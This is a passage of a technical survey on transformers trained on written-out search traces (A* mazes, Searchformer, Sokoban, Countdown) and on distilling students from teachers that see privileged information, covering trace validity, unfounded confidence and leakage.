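Miłosz and colleagues found that BT4's accuracy on forced mates declines gradually with their length, from 99.9% for mate in one to 92.6% for mate in three, 77.2% for mate in four and 58.0% for mate in five. This also differs from an exhaustive search to a fixed depth, which finds every mate within that depth. A mate in four ends on the seventh move, counting both sides' moves, and Cruz's probe of the older network found almost nothing that far ahead. BT4 may look further ahead than the older network, but it may not need to, because it gets a new board after every reply and has to find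 only the next move, which an exposed king is often enough to suggest.

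## Transformers trained on written-out maze searches

Unlike the chess networks, a transformer trained on the text of whole searches can write out its own search before it answers. If every step is correct, the transformer has carried out the search in its written text, without a search program running. Mazes are good for testing whether this happens because a short program can check each step.

### A* in a maze of nine cells

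A* ("A star") is a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths. For each cell $n$ that it reaches, it records $g(n)$, the number of steps from the start, and $h(n)$, an estimate of the number left to the goal. In these mazes $h$ is the Manhattan distance, which counts the columns and rows between the cell and the goal and ignores walls. The sum $f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$ estimates the length of the shortest path through that cell.

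A* keeps an open list of cells that it has reached but not yet explored. At each step it closes the open cell with the lowest $f$, moving it to a closed list and adding its free neighbours to the open list. Once it closes the goal, it traces the path back to the start. Because the Manhattan distance never exceeds the true distance, no path is shorter than the one it finds.

Lehnert and colleagues illustrate their trace format with a three-by-three maze. The start is at column 0, row 2; the goal is at column 1, row 0; and a wall is beside the start, at column 1, row 2. The notes on the right are not part of the trace.

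```
create 0 2 c0 c3    start: g = 0, h = 3
close  0 2 c0 c3
create 0 1 c1 c2    the only free neighbour
close  0 1 c1 c2
create 0 0 c2 c1    two new cells, both with f = 3
create 1 1 c2 c1
close  0 0 c2 c1    a tie, which A* settles for 0 0
create 1 0 c3 c0    the goal
close  1 0 c3 c0
plan 0 2
plan 0 1
plan 0 0
plan 1 0
```

A `create` line means that A* has added a cell to the open list, and a `close` line means that it has explored the cell. Each line gives the cell's column and row, then $g$ and $h$. A* could also have gone through cell 1 1, since both routes take three steps. Every maze has exactly one correct trace if A* breaks ties by a fixed rule, but can have many if it breaks them at random.

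### Searchformer and Stream of Search

In 2024, Lehnert and colleagues at Meta trained some transformers from scratch on sequences containing a maze, its trace and its plan, and others on the maze and plan alone. In the version with fixed tie-breaking, they counted an output as correct only if it matched A*'s word for word. For more than 90% of the test mazes, the trace-trained models wrote thousands of words and numbers without a mistake. To do this, they probably had to apply the rules of the maze correctly at each step, at least in mazes like the ones they had trained on. With 100,000 training examples or fewer, the plan-only models did far worse.

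They then moved to Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and tried to shorten the traces. They had a trained model write 32 different solutions to each training puzzle. If the shortest one that ended in an optimal plan was shorter than the original A* trace, it replaced that trace in the training data. They fine-tuned the model on the new data and repeated the process twice. The resulting model, Searchformer, found an optimal plan for 93.7% of 200 unseen puzzles. On the puzzles it solved optimally, its traces were on average 26.8% shorter than A*'s.

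The 93.7% figure uses a lenient measure that counts a puzzle as solved if any of 64 attempts ended in an optimal plan, whatever the trace contained. The advantage over plan-only training was modest on these puzzles. A plan-only model of the same size, 45 million parameters, reached 86.8%, and one with about 750 million reached 92.2%. If plans that work but take too many steps also count, the large plan-only model scored slightly higher than Searchformer, at 96.5% to 95.5%.

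The traces could be shorter because the model has learned where solutions tend to lie, in which case an amortised answer would be guiding the written search. A* with random tie-breaking sometimes tries the right branch first by chance, and keeping the shortest successful traces selects those searches, so a model trained on them could learn to make the same choices. But the selection tested only the final plan, so traces could also get shorter by leaving out steps that a proper search needs.

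In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a model on searches in Countdown, a game in which the player combines numbers to reach a target. For example, the player can make 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44 with (74 + 24) − (36 + 44). The training texts came from twelve simple search strategies and included all their dead ends. Only 57% of the searches reached the target, but the model trained on them solved 51.27% of new problems, compared with 25.73% for a model trained only on optimal solutions. After further training that rewarded or selected its own successful searches, the model solved about 36% of a set of training problems that the original search had failed to solve.

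The Countdown model made about two arithmetic errors per search. *ChainSearch* (2026) reports that a model trained on arithmetic searches also produced arithmetic errors and inconsistent states, although its training loss was stable. Such errors limit what a Countdown model can solve, because the solution has to appear in the written search. A maze model writes its plan separately after the trace, so the plan can be right even when the trace is wrong.

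### A program that replays the trace

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) wrote a validator that checks a maze trace line by line, tracking the open and closed lists that the trace implies. It rejects the trace at the first line that is malformed, enters a wall, creates a cell that is not next to the last closed one, or closes a cell that is not open. The trace must also close the goal, and the plan must be the path that the trace leads to.

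In the nine-cell maze, `create 1 2` would fail because that cell is a wall. A plan through 1 1 would also fail, even though it is a shortest path, because the search in the trace reached the goal from 0 0. None of the listed errors concerns the order in which cells are closed, so a trace can pass without following A*'s rule of choosing the lowest $f$. The validator is therefore a better test of whether the model has learned the dynamics than of whether it runs A*.

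Such a check is possible because each line has one exact meaning. Ordinary prose is much harder to replay, including the reasoning text, rewritten from search trees, that was used to train the agent Dyna-Mind.

Valmeekam and colleagues applied the validator to the original maze models from the Searchformer project and found that many correct plans followed invalid traces. They then trained models from scratch, each with about 380 million parameters, on 500,000 mazes of 30 by 30 cells. Some models were trained only on the plans, and others on correct A* traces followed by the plans. For a third group, they shuffled the traces among the mazes, so each maze was followed by a search through an unrelated maze and then by its own correct plan. These swapped traces still look like A* but contain nothing about the maze being solved.

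They used five kinds of maze. Wilson, Kruskal and corridor mazes, named here after the algorithm that generates them or their shape, have no loops, so only one route connects any two cells. Caves have open chambers and looping passages. Scattered-wall mazes, the kind used for Searchformer, have walls at random positions. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 test mazes for which each model wrote a plan that reached the goal and, in brackets, the percentage of those plans that followed a valid trace.

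| Test mazes | Wilson-trained, no traces | Wilson-trained, correct traces | Wilson-trained, swapped traces | Scattered-trained, correct traces | Scattered-trained, swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 10.0 | 79.9 (97.7) | 83.3 (0) | 40.8 (89.0) | 45.8 (0) |
| Kruskal | 6.9 | 83.2 (97.2) | 85.0 (0) | 44.6 (93.0) | 51.0 (0) |
| Corridor | 0.0 | 54.0 (92.0) | 52.6 (0) | 19.9 (85.4) | 29.0 (0) |
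| Cave | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.7 (0) | 62.1 (85.2) | 95.4 (0) |
| Scattered walls | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 (0) | 56.2 (81.1) | 89.1 (0) |

### Correct plans after the wrong search

Among models trained and tested on Wilson mazes, the one trained without traces solved 100 of 1,000 mazes, the one trained with correct traces solved 799, and the one trained with swapped traces solved 833. About 781 of the 799 correct plans followed a valid trace, but none of the 833 did. Training with traces raised the number of mazes solved by about 700, whether or not the traces were correct. The 34-maze lead for swapped traces is close to what chance could produce.

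On mazes with scattered walls, the swapped-trace model solved 891 and the correct-trace model solved 562, a difference that chance cannot explain. The swapped-trace model still led, 86.8% to 64.9%, when the researchers repeated the training from different random starting weights, and it did about as well when they shuffled the traces differently.

A correct plan is therefore no evidence that the model performed the search it wrote down. Anyone who looked only at the plans would have rated the swapped-trace model at least as highly as the model that searched properly.

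The swapped-trace result doesn't rule out that the correct-trace models rely on what they write, since two models can get the same score in different ways. Over all five kinds of maze, 42.6% of the Wilson-trained model's traces were valid, which leaves about 2,870 invalid ones out of 5,000. Based on the percentages in the table, about 85 of these, or 3%, led to a correct plan. For the model trained on scattered walls, the figure is about 10%. So when a trace was invalid, the plan usually failed too. Part of this link is trivial, because many of the invalid traces were malformed, and the models often kept writing up to their length limit without producing a usable plan. But the link is what one would expect if the correct-trace models relied on their traces.

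In harder mazes, correct plans came with valid traces less often. Valmeekam and colleagues trained another model on 50,000 Wilson mazes with traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens (the units of text that the model reads and writes). The model solved 67.8% of new mazes in this range, and 87.9% of its correct plans had valid traces. On mazes whose A* traces have 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, it solved only 16.2%, and 51.8% of its correct plans had valid traces. They conclude that the model had learned the style of the algorithm without its mechanism. That seems too strong, because its traces were mostly valid in mazes like those it was trained on. A model can learn the right steps and still lose track of the search in a text longer than any it has seen. Even so, what this model learned did not generalize to longer searches as A* itself would.

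Rewarding correct plans can make valid traces less common. After reinforcement learning, the model trained on correct traces for mazes with scattered walls solved 89.1% of such mazes, up from 56.2%, but the share of its correct plans with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The model trained on Wilson mazes improved without this decline. A reward for correct plans does not itself favour valid traces, so traces stay valid only if the model still relies on them to produce correct plans.

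### Why irrelevant text might help

One possible explanation for the swapped-trace result is extra computation. A transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token, and the computation for later tokens can use the internal results from earlier ones. A 2,000-token trace therefore adds 2,000 steps of computation between reading the maze and writing the plan, whatever the tokens are. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues on related grounds that we should see reasoning tokens as carrying the state of a computation and disregard their meaning as English.

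In many tasks, the tokens openly record intermediate results. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) reports that models do almost as well when their training texts keep only the numbers and symbols, which suggests that the text mainly serves to store these results. The wording of a swapped trace can't store them, because the model learned to write words that are unrelated to the maze. Any useful computation must therefore happen in the activations. The model may be computing a path while it writes, but the text doesn't show how.

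Alternatively, the models without traces may have been undertrained. A plan is much shorter than a trace, so they learned less from each example. Lehnert and colleagues had found that plan-only models partly catch up when they have enough data. If the models were undertrained, the swapped traces may have helped by teaching general facts about mazes, such as which cells are neighbours, and the extra computation at answer time may matter less.

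Valmeekam and colleagues' test of a larger model supports this doubt about the baseline. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model already trained on a wide range of text, on 50,000 Wilson mazes, with the traces written in English sentences. When trained without traces, it solved 99.7% of new Wilson mazes, although they caution that its earlier training may have included maze problems. The three methods differed more on the corridor mazes, where the model solved 78.2% when trained without traces, 99.3% with correct traces and 76.6% with swapped ones.

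The paper describes these results as largely consistent with those of the small models, but the central finding is reversed, because the content of the traces clearly mattered in this model. Training on correct traces worked better than training on swapped traces for all five kinds of maze. Training on swapped traces worked better than training without traces for only one kind, scattered walls, where the model solved 0.7%. When trained on correct traces, the model produced valid traces for all the corridor mazes it planned correctly, so it had learned to carry out the search in writing on a kind of maze it had not trained on. In caves it did worse with correct traces (53.4%) than with none (61.5%), and only a third of its correct plans there had valid traces.

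Results with less data and in other tasks are also mixed. An earlier version of *Beyond Semantics* reports that, with 50,000 scattered-wall training mazes instead of 500,000, the model trained on correct traces solved 47.0% of new mazes of that kind and the model trained on swapped traces solved 23.4%. In Sokoban, neither kind of trace helped. The model without traces solved 18.1% of the test puzzles, the correct-trace model 1.1% and the swapped-trace model 2.3%. Those last two scores are too low to compare.

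Puduppully and colleagues found a clearer limit in their school-maths experiments. Models trained on swapped solutions did well on short problems, but on problems of 20 to 23 operations, longer than any in training, they scored 16% to 17%, when always answering zero would score about 15%. Models trained on correct solutions scored 58% to 83% on these longer problems. Apparently, extra computation was enough for short problems, but longer ones required intermediate results that were about the problem itself.

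A trace can store such results without being valid. When Puduppully and colleagues lightly scrambled the correct solutions before training, accuracy on the long problems stayed as high as with clean ones, although none of the written solutions passed the checker. An invalid trace may be unrelated to the problem, or it may contain nearly everything the model needs in slightly garbled form. The share of valid traces doesn't distinguish between these cases, so a corrupted-trace test needs to vary how much useful content the corruption leaves.

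### Marking where each step comes from

The layout of a correct trace can also affect how much a model learns from it. Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?*, first trained transformers to traverse a tree, returning to a parent only after visiting all its children. In the usual format, the record of visited children is scattered over the earlier text. If the model retrieves each of $k$ children correctly with probability $r$, it retrieves all of them correctly with probability about $r^k$, which is only 72% for $r = 0.99$ and 32 children. The measured accuracy fell in roughly this way as $k$ grew. Listing the visited children again at each step largely solved the problem.

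In a second experiment, on logic and colouring puzzles, the models had to decide whether to continue or backtrack. The right decision depends only on the current state, but the models' decisions also depended on how they had reached it. They had learned patterns in the solver's history instead of the rule. Blocking their access to earlier steps removed this dependence.

Kang, Teh and Lee (2026), in *LinTree*, tested a smaller change. They wrote the same searches in two formats, one of which gives every state a number and states which earlier state each step starts from. Here are three steps from a search on a grid, first without and then with these parent pointers:

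```
EXPAND ACT U -> A=(6,6)
EXPAND ACT U -> A=(5,6)
EXPAND ACT L -> A=(6,5)

EXPAND sid=0 ACT U -> sid=1 A=(6,6)
EXPAND sid=1 ACT U -> sid=2 A=(5,6)
EXPAND sid=1 ACT L -> sid=3 A=(6,5)
```

The last step goes left from (6,6), not from (5,6). The numbers make this explicit, while in the plain format the model must infer it from the coordinates.

They fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a small pretrained model, on 20,000 searches for each of three tasks: stacking blocks, navigating a grid and a Sokoban with two boxes. Then they applied reinforcement learning with the reward

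$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{trace valid and plan correct}]\left(1 - \lambda\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^{t}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of search steps, $\lambda = 0.005$ and $\gamma = 0.99$. A correct solution after 50 steps earns about 0.80, and one with an invalid trace earns nothing, however good the plan. For comparison, they also had a conventional program run the search, with the same language model trained to score the possible moves. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, with the average number of search steps in brackets.

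| Method | Blocks | Grid | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, no pointers | 90.0 (9.1) | 90.6 (15.4) | 74.8 (68.2) |
| Fine-tuned, pointers | 89.6 (9.1) | 95.2 (15.6) | 85.6 (73.3) |
| Then reinforcement learning, no pointers | 97.3 (8.3) | 94.9 (14.8) | 85.9 (63.5) |
| Then reinforcement learning, pointers | 100.0 (7.3) | 100.0 (14.3) | 89.6 (52.8) |
| Search program with learned scores | 99.8 (8.6) | 100.0 (17.0) | 99.1 (64.1) |

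After reinforcement learning, the pointers improved both success and efficiency in every task, but the reduction in Sokoban steps is uncertain because the averages have margins of three to four steps.

Much of the benefit of pointers came from helping the model read the plan off the finished search. After fine-tuning alone, the Sokoban model without pointers failed on 25.2% of puzzles, and in 81% of those failures its written search had reached the goal by a usable path. Such failures made up about 20% of all puzzles, compared with 8% for the model with pointers. If the written search only gave the model more computation, it's hard to see why labelling the branches would help it find the path.

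Most of the remaining failures in Sokoban came from illegal moves, such as pushing a box into an occupied cell. When Kang and colleagues prevented the model that used pointers from writing such moves, its success rate rose from 89.6% to 98.9%. The model had learned where to search better than it had learned the rules. *Learning When to Abort in Transformer Planning* (2026) takes a related approach, in which the model learns to flag an invalid step and an outside program restarts the attempt.

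Kang and colleagues tested one small model on three tasks in which the whole situation is visible, and they did not train on swapped traces. Their result is compatible with Valmeekam and colleagues' result, since a model can use accurate, well-labelled traces well and still learn to answer another way when trained on useless traces. An experiment needs a control without the search to measure how much of a gain is due to the search itself, such as the control Molfetta and colleagues used with their game records.

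## Students of a teacher that has seen the answer

A model that solves mazes has the whole maze in its prompt, so in principle it can work out everything its teacher did. Other teachers have seen things the student never will, such as an opponent's cards or the contents of a closed drawer. For example, the search trees behind the agent Dyna-Mind reveal where objects are hidden in a simulated house. In the envelope game, a student that copied such a teacher expressed certainty without grounds. A short proof shows that training cannot make up for this kind of missing information, and several experiments from 2026 measured what happens to language models that learn from better-informed teachers.

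### The best a student can do

In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answer and the teacher scores each word. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (Hossain, Kousar and Tourni, 2026) studies a version in which the teacher and the student are the same model, but the teacher's prompt also contains a worked solution.

Let $z$ be everything the student can see, meaning the problem and the words so far. Let $R$ be the privileged information, $q(a\mid z,R)$ the probability that the teacher gives to the next word $a$, and $p(a\mid z)$ the probability that the student gives to it. Training pushes down the forward KL divergence, a measure of how badly $p$ fits $q$, averaged over the values of $R$ that are compatible with $z$:

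$$\mathbb{E}_{R\mid z}\left[\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\right]=\mathbb{E}_{R\mid z}\left[\sum_a q(a\mid z,R)\,\log\frac{q(a\mid z,R)}{p(a\mid z)}\right]$$

Hossain and colleagues prove that the best student matches the average teacher, $\bar q(a\mid z)=\mathbb{E}_{R\mid z}[q(a\mid z,R)]$. To see why, write $\log\frac{q}{p}$ as $\log\frac{q}{\bar q}+\log\frac{\bar q}{p}$. The second logarithm does not depend on $R$, so averaging over $R$ turns the $q$ in front of it into $\bar q$, and the loss splits into two parts:

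$$\mathbb{E}_{R\mid z}\left[\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\right]=\mathbb{E}_{R\mid z}\left[\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\bar q)\right]+\mathrm{KL}(\bar q\,\|\,p)$$

The last term is never negative, and it is zero only when $p=\bar q$. The term before it does not contain $p$, so changing the student cannot reduce it. That earlier term equals the conditional mutual information $I(A;R\mid Z=z)$, which measures how much the teacher's next word reveals about $R$ to someone who already has $z$.

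Suppose a mug is in one of four closed drawers, each equally likely. The teacher has looked and writes "The mug is in drawer 3", or whichever number is right. Every other word is the same in all the teacher's texts, so the student learns those words perfectly. The teacher puts all its probability on the correct number, but the student hasn't looked, so its best prediction is the average over the four cases, which gives each drawer a probability of a quarter. Its remaining loss is $\log\frac{1}{1/4}=\log 4$, about 1.39 with natural logarithms, wherever the mug is.

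The best student therefore names each drawer a quarter of the time, with as little hedging as the teacher, and is wrong three times in four. It never writes "The mug could be in any of them", because the teacher never writes that, wherever the mug is. The student's uncertainty shows only in the probabilities it assigns to the word that names the drawer, which a reader of the finished sentence doesn't see.

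Supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's finished texts leads to the same best student. Its loss differs from the one above only by a term for the randomness of the teacher's wording, which the student can't affect. Some methods reverse the roles of $p$ and $q$ in the divergence, which makes the best student a geometric average of the teachers. If the teacher gives the wrong drawers a little probability, this student also divides its guesses evenly among the four.

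The limit of log 4 holds only for new kitchens. A student that sees the same thousand kitchens repeatedly can memorise where the mug was in each from an incidental detail such as the colour of the tiles. Its training loss can then fall almost to zero, so a training loss below log 4 is a sign of overfitting here. If the student is just as confident in unfamiliar kitchens, putting 97% on one drawer and 1% on each of the other three, its average loss there is about 3.5.

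Hossain and colleagues note that their proof doesn't exactly describe their own training, because they cap each word's contribution to the loss. They also note that a worked solution follows from the problem, so a sufficiently able student could find it alone. In mathematics, the gap is therefore largely one of computation and can shrink as students improve. In the kitchen example, however, even an ideal student couldn't infer the mug's location from anything in the kitchen.

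### The student's own sentence as evidence

In the teacher's texts, whoever opens the drawer just named always finds the mug. A student that has picked drawer 3 at random will therefore go on to predict, with certainty, that the mug is there. *Shaking the foundations* calls this self-delusion and explains it with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows the contents always opens the right box. Let $\theta$ be the position of the prize, $a$ the box chosen and $o$ the outcome. A model of the expert's records computes

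$$P(o=\text{prize}\mid a)=\sum_\theta P(o=\text{prize}\mid\theta,a)\,P(\theta\mid a)=1$$

because the expert's choice reveals $\theta$. The model's own choice reveals nothing, so the right calculation leaves the beliefs about $\theta$ as they were:

$$P(o=\text{prize}\mid \mathrm{do}(a))=\sum_\theta P(o=\text{prize}\mid\theta,a)\,P(\theta)=\tfrac12$$

The notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$ comes from the study of causation and marks an action that someone chose without knowing $\theta$. With four drawers, the answer is a quarter. Ordinary next-word training doesn't distinguish between words the model wrote and words it received, so it teaches the first calculation.

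A model's self-delusion can persist even when it observes evidence against it. Ortega and colleagues simulated a gambling machine with five arms, where the best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows the best arm chooses it 60% of the time. A model that imitated this expert without knowing the best arm, and treated its own choices as evidence of which arm was best, settled on a wrong arm in two of the three runs shown. In one run it chose the same wrong arm in 19 of 20 rounds, although it won only five times. When the model treated its choices as its own actions and not as evidence, it ended up choosing mostly the best arm in all three runs. The two methods give similar results when observations reveal the hidden fact, but a model that writes its whole answer at once makes no observations.

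### Teachers that stop hesitating

A teacher that has seen the solution also writes differently. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, gave a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, 100 maths problems that it solved at most half the time. They varied how much help the prompt contained and counted the model's uses of ten words that often signal doubt, such as "wait", "maybe" and "perhaps".

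| Help in the prompt | Correct | Tokens | Doubt words | Doubt words per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| Solution without its long reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| An answer the model wrote after seeing the full solution | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| Full solution | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

They then fine-tuned one copy of the model on 800 correct answers it had written without help, and another copy on 800 correct answers it had written with the full solution in view. On AIME24, a set of 30 questions from an American maths contest, the original model scored 54.8%, the copy trained on unaided answers scored 51.0%, and the copy trained on guided answers scored 20.2%. On MATH500, an easier set, the scores were 92.2%, 90.9% and 65.5%, respectively. Both training sets contained only correct answers, so filtering for correctness would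 not have prevented the damage.

On-policy training did not prevent it either. When the student wrote its own answers and a teacher with the full solution scored them, accuracy on AIME24 fell by about 40%. GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, raised accuracy slightly. The drop was smaller when the teacher saw only the short version of the solution, and larger when the researchers kept updating the teacher along with the student, probably because each increase in the student's confidence then carried over to the teacher.

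The guided answers were about a sixth as long as the unaided ones, so these students also learned to stop early. To test the role of doubt more directly, Kim and colleagues penalised the ten doubt words during GRPO, without showing any model a solution. Accuracy fell again, though less than under self-distillation. This supports their view that losing expressions of doubt contributes to the decline, but the penalty also shortened the answers, so the test doesn't fully separate the effect of doubt from that of length.

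The same team had already trained models to stop expressing doubt without using any privileged information. In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) told five models to solve problems without expressing uncertainty, then fine-tuned each model on 800 of its own correct answers. The table gives the percentage of AIME24 questions that each model answered correctly, and the drop as a number of questions.

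| Model | Before | After training on answers without doubt | Drop, out of 30 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 80.0% | 43.3% | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 50.0% | 30.0% | 6 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 16.7% | 3.3% | 4 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 16.7% | 10.0% | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.3% | 6.7% | 2 |

Some of these drops amount to only a few questions. Robert and Qader (2026) warn in their review, *One Symptom, Three Levers*, that two runs of one model on AIME can differ by up to fifteen points. All five scores fell, but only the two DeepSeek models lost more than fifteen points.

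Prompting a model to doubt its solution can help even without telling it what is wrong. Kim and colleagues cut off failed solutions at various points and inserted a sentence such as "Wait, is that correct?" before letting the model continue. About 15% of the failed attempts then reached the right answer. Near the end of a solution, continuing without the inserted sentence rescued almost none. Yet the doubts that reasoning models raise unprompted are poor signs of error. As judged by GPT-5, only about a quarter of the corrections that arose from doubt alone concerned reasoning that was actually wrong. Doubt words seem to work mainly as a cue to check again. That helps in mathematics, where checking can uncover a mistake, but rereading the prompt can't reveal where the mug is, because the prompt doesn't contain that information.

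*Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) reports a related effect. Fuller privileged information made points where reasoning can change direction rarer in a thinking model (one that reasons at length before answering), but had little effect on a model trained to follow instructions directly. According to Robert and Qader, accuracy fell by up to 17% in relative terms across five thinking models.

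These results can be consistent with the proof, which implies that an imitator is at least as uncertain as its teachers are on average. The student with the mug is uncertain about one word, but its answer expresses no doubt. Something similar may happen in practice. Hossain and colleagues saw the entropy of a small student's word choices, a measure of their spread, rise to 0.70 under standard self-distillation, compared with 0.49 under a variant that trained mostly on the student's successful attempts. Robert and Qader describe an experiment in which self-distillation raised a model's success rate from 71.9% to 73.4%, while the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 83.6% to 78.5%. This model had higher entropy than one trained with GRPO but found fewer different ways to reach a solution. High entropy at individual words therefore doesn't show that a model considers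 alternatives or admits doubt.

### Looking for leaks

Privileged information can also appear in what a model writes. In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026), Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues trained agents that plan trips or serve shop customers by calling software tools. The teacher's prompt contained information from a stronger model's successful runs, such as the list of tools it had called. The researchers counted a run as leaking if it contained a telltale word such as "hint", "secret" or "privileged".

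During training, when the prompt contained the information, the share of leaking runs rose. Penalizing the telltale words lowered that share somewhat without noticeably affecting performance. When the researchers tested an 8-billion-parameter student without the information, its leaks did not increase over 300 training steps. This is reassuring about one kind of wording, but the test would miss an agent that acts on a fact it could not know. For example, "The mug is in drawer 3" contains none of the listed words. Catching such a claim requires comparing each stated fact with what the student had observed by that point.

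*Leaky Students* (2026) treats leakage as a privacy problem and examines whether someone with access to the finished student can tell which reference answers its teacher had seen. The student never trains on those answers directly, but they shape the teacher's word probabilities, which the student learns to match.

Leaks also make it hard to judge whether information is worth giving to a teacher from how many more tasks the teacher solves with it. *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Zou, Penaloza and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 kinds of privileged information on three agent benchmarks, using three students. On ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, the informed teacher could copy the last action of a successful run without the steps before it. On a customer-service benchmark, it could read out the answer without making the required changes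 to the database. Across the nine pairs of student and benchmark, the correlation between the teacher's gain and the trained student's performance ranged from −0.56 to 0.96.

Zou and colleagues had more success with a measure of where the privileged information changes the teacher's judgement. They had a language model mark the mistaken steps in failed runs, then calculated how much more the information lowered the probability of the student's words at those steps than at the same positions in other attempts. This difference correlated positively with the trained student's performance in all nine pairs, though the correlation was as low as 0.10 in one.

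### When the extra information helped

In Penaloza and colleagues' experiments, methods that used privileged information improved scores more than ordinary reinforcement learning did. On unseen trip-planning tasks, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 23.6% before training, 27.5% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 37.5% after on-policy self-distillation. Their best method, which also trains the teacher to use the information, reached 44.1%. On the shop tasks, the four scores were 3.4%, 23.9%, 27.3% and 31.1%, in the same order.

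A list of tool calls shows the teacher what to look up, and the student can look it up too. Robert and Qader propose more generally that privileged information helps only if the student can reconstruct it when it has to answer. They take an example from robotics, in which a driving program that knows the exact layout of the street trains another that has only a camera. The imitation works because the camera image shows most of what matters. In terms of the proof, whatever the student can reconstruct from $z$ adds nothing to $I(A;R\mid Z=z)$.

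The criterion fits many of the results, but the type of student also matters. In Zou and colleagues' study, students generally learned more from records of successful runs than from summaries or checklists. Students that follow instructions directly improved further on two benchmarks when the records included the environment's replies. A thinking model did worse on the customer-service tasks when the records included those replies or the stronger model's reasoning. It could already solve 88.9% of these tasks within four attempts, so it had less room to improve and already had good habits that the training could disrupt.

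Narrow tasks are another favourable case. Kim and colleagues contrast their maths results with earlier gains on a chemistry set with only six types of question. When they used self-distillation on 128 maths problems or fewer, the students quickly reached high scores on those problems, with answers up to eight times shorter. But the same students did worse on new contest questions, and the drop was largest for the smallest training sets.

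For agents, success is also weak evidence that stated predictions have a basis. An agent that wrongly announces that the mug is in drawer 3 can open the drawer, find it empty and try the next one. The wrong prediction doesn't lower its benchmark score, which depends only on completing the task.

### Facts that are new to the model

Fine-tuning on facts that a model has never met creates a similar gap. The person who writes the training answer knows a date or a name that the model doesn't. Unlike the position of the mug, such a fact stays the same, so the model can memorise it. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) tested how this affects the model's other knowledge by varying the share of new facts in a set of questions that the model had to answer from memory. The model learned the new facts much more slowly than those that agreed with what it already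 knew, and its tendency to hallucinate rose linearly as it learned them.

Later work suggests how this happens. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites findings that fine-tuned models imitate the unfamiliar examples in their training set when answering unfamiliar questions, and that newly learned names become more likely even where they are irrelevant. It also notes that earlier experiments mixed different types of knowledge, so the size of the effect may vary between them.

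*Gradual Learning* (2024) cites research in which fine-tuning only on facts the model would probably get right gave better test accuracy and less overfitting than fine-tuning on everything. If models copy how the answers to unfamiliar questions are written, a trainer could also keep those questions and write answers that admit ignorance. These experiments concern factual questions, but the same reasoning applies to a trace that predicts something the student cannot know.

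### Changing the training

On-policy training can correct self-delusion. *Shaking the foundations* recommends that the student make its own choice before the expert reveals what they would have done. A student trained this way, and shown the real outcomes of its choices, learns that a drawer it names holds the mug only a quarter of the time. It can't learn this from a fixed set of expert records, because they don't include what would have happened after a different choice.

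However, the student still doesn't know where the mug is. Suppose it writes "drawer 3" when the mug is in drawer 1, and the teacher prefers "no, drawer 1" as the next words. Averaged over all cases, the student learns to confirm its guess a quarter of the time and to switch to another drawer the rest of the time, with no more reason for the correction than for the guess.

It also matters which of the student's attempts the teacher scores. Hossain and colleagues cut a 1.7-billion-parameter student's attempts short and let the model finish them. On attempts that had failed, the model reached the right answer 77% of the time with the worked solution and 37% without it. On attempts that had succeeded, the figures were 99% and 95%. The worked solution therefore helps most on failed attempts, where the student is least able to reproduce the teacher's judgement. About 70% of standard training is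 on attempts that never reach a correct answer.

They changed the method to train almost only on attempts with a correct final answer. They also replaced the worked solution in the teacher's prompt with another of the student's attempts, usually one that had not reached a correct answer. The table shows the average gain over the untrained model on three maths contests, in percentage points.

| Student size | Standard self-distillation | Successful attempts, no worked solution |
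|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| 4B | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| 8B | 0.1 | 3.2 |

The larger models were trained only once, and the difference at 1.7B is within the noise. When the standard method had a larger training budget, its deficit shrank to 0.1 points at 4B and 1.0 at 8B. Still, the new method did at least as well without written solutions, though it generated four times as many attempts.

Two other studies suggest that giving a teacher more information does not always improve its guidance. In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026), a teacher with the solution chose how the student should continue after an error. Compared with the student's own choices, the teacher's choices raised the success rate from 57.4% to 63.1% at 1.7B parameters, but made no reliable difference at 4B or 8B. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026)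 kept the reference solutions fixed and found that changing the attempts the student trained on could reverse the effect on other tasks.

The most direct remedy is to remove from the target whatever the student can't infer. If the teacher wrote "The mug is in one of the four drawers, so I will start with drawer 1" in every kitchen, its text would not depend on where the mug is, and the student could match it perfectly. The teacher's actions have to change too. If it writes the cautious sentence but always opens the right drawer first, its choice of drawer still reveals where the mug is, and the student incurs the loss of log 4 on the action instead of the prediction. Telling a teacher to feign ignorance, as in the training of the chess model C1, carries the same risk.

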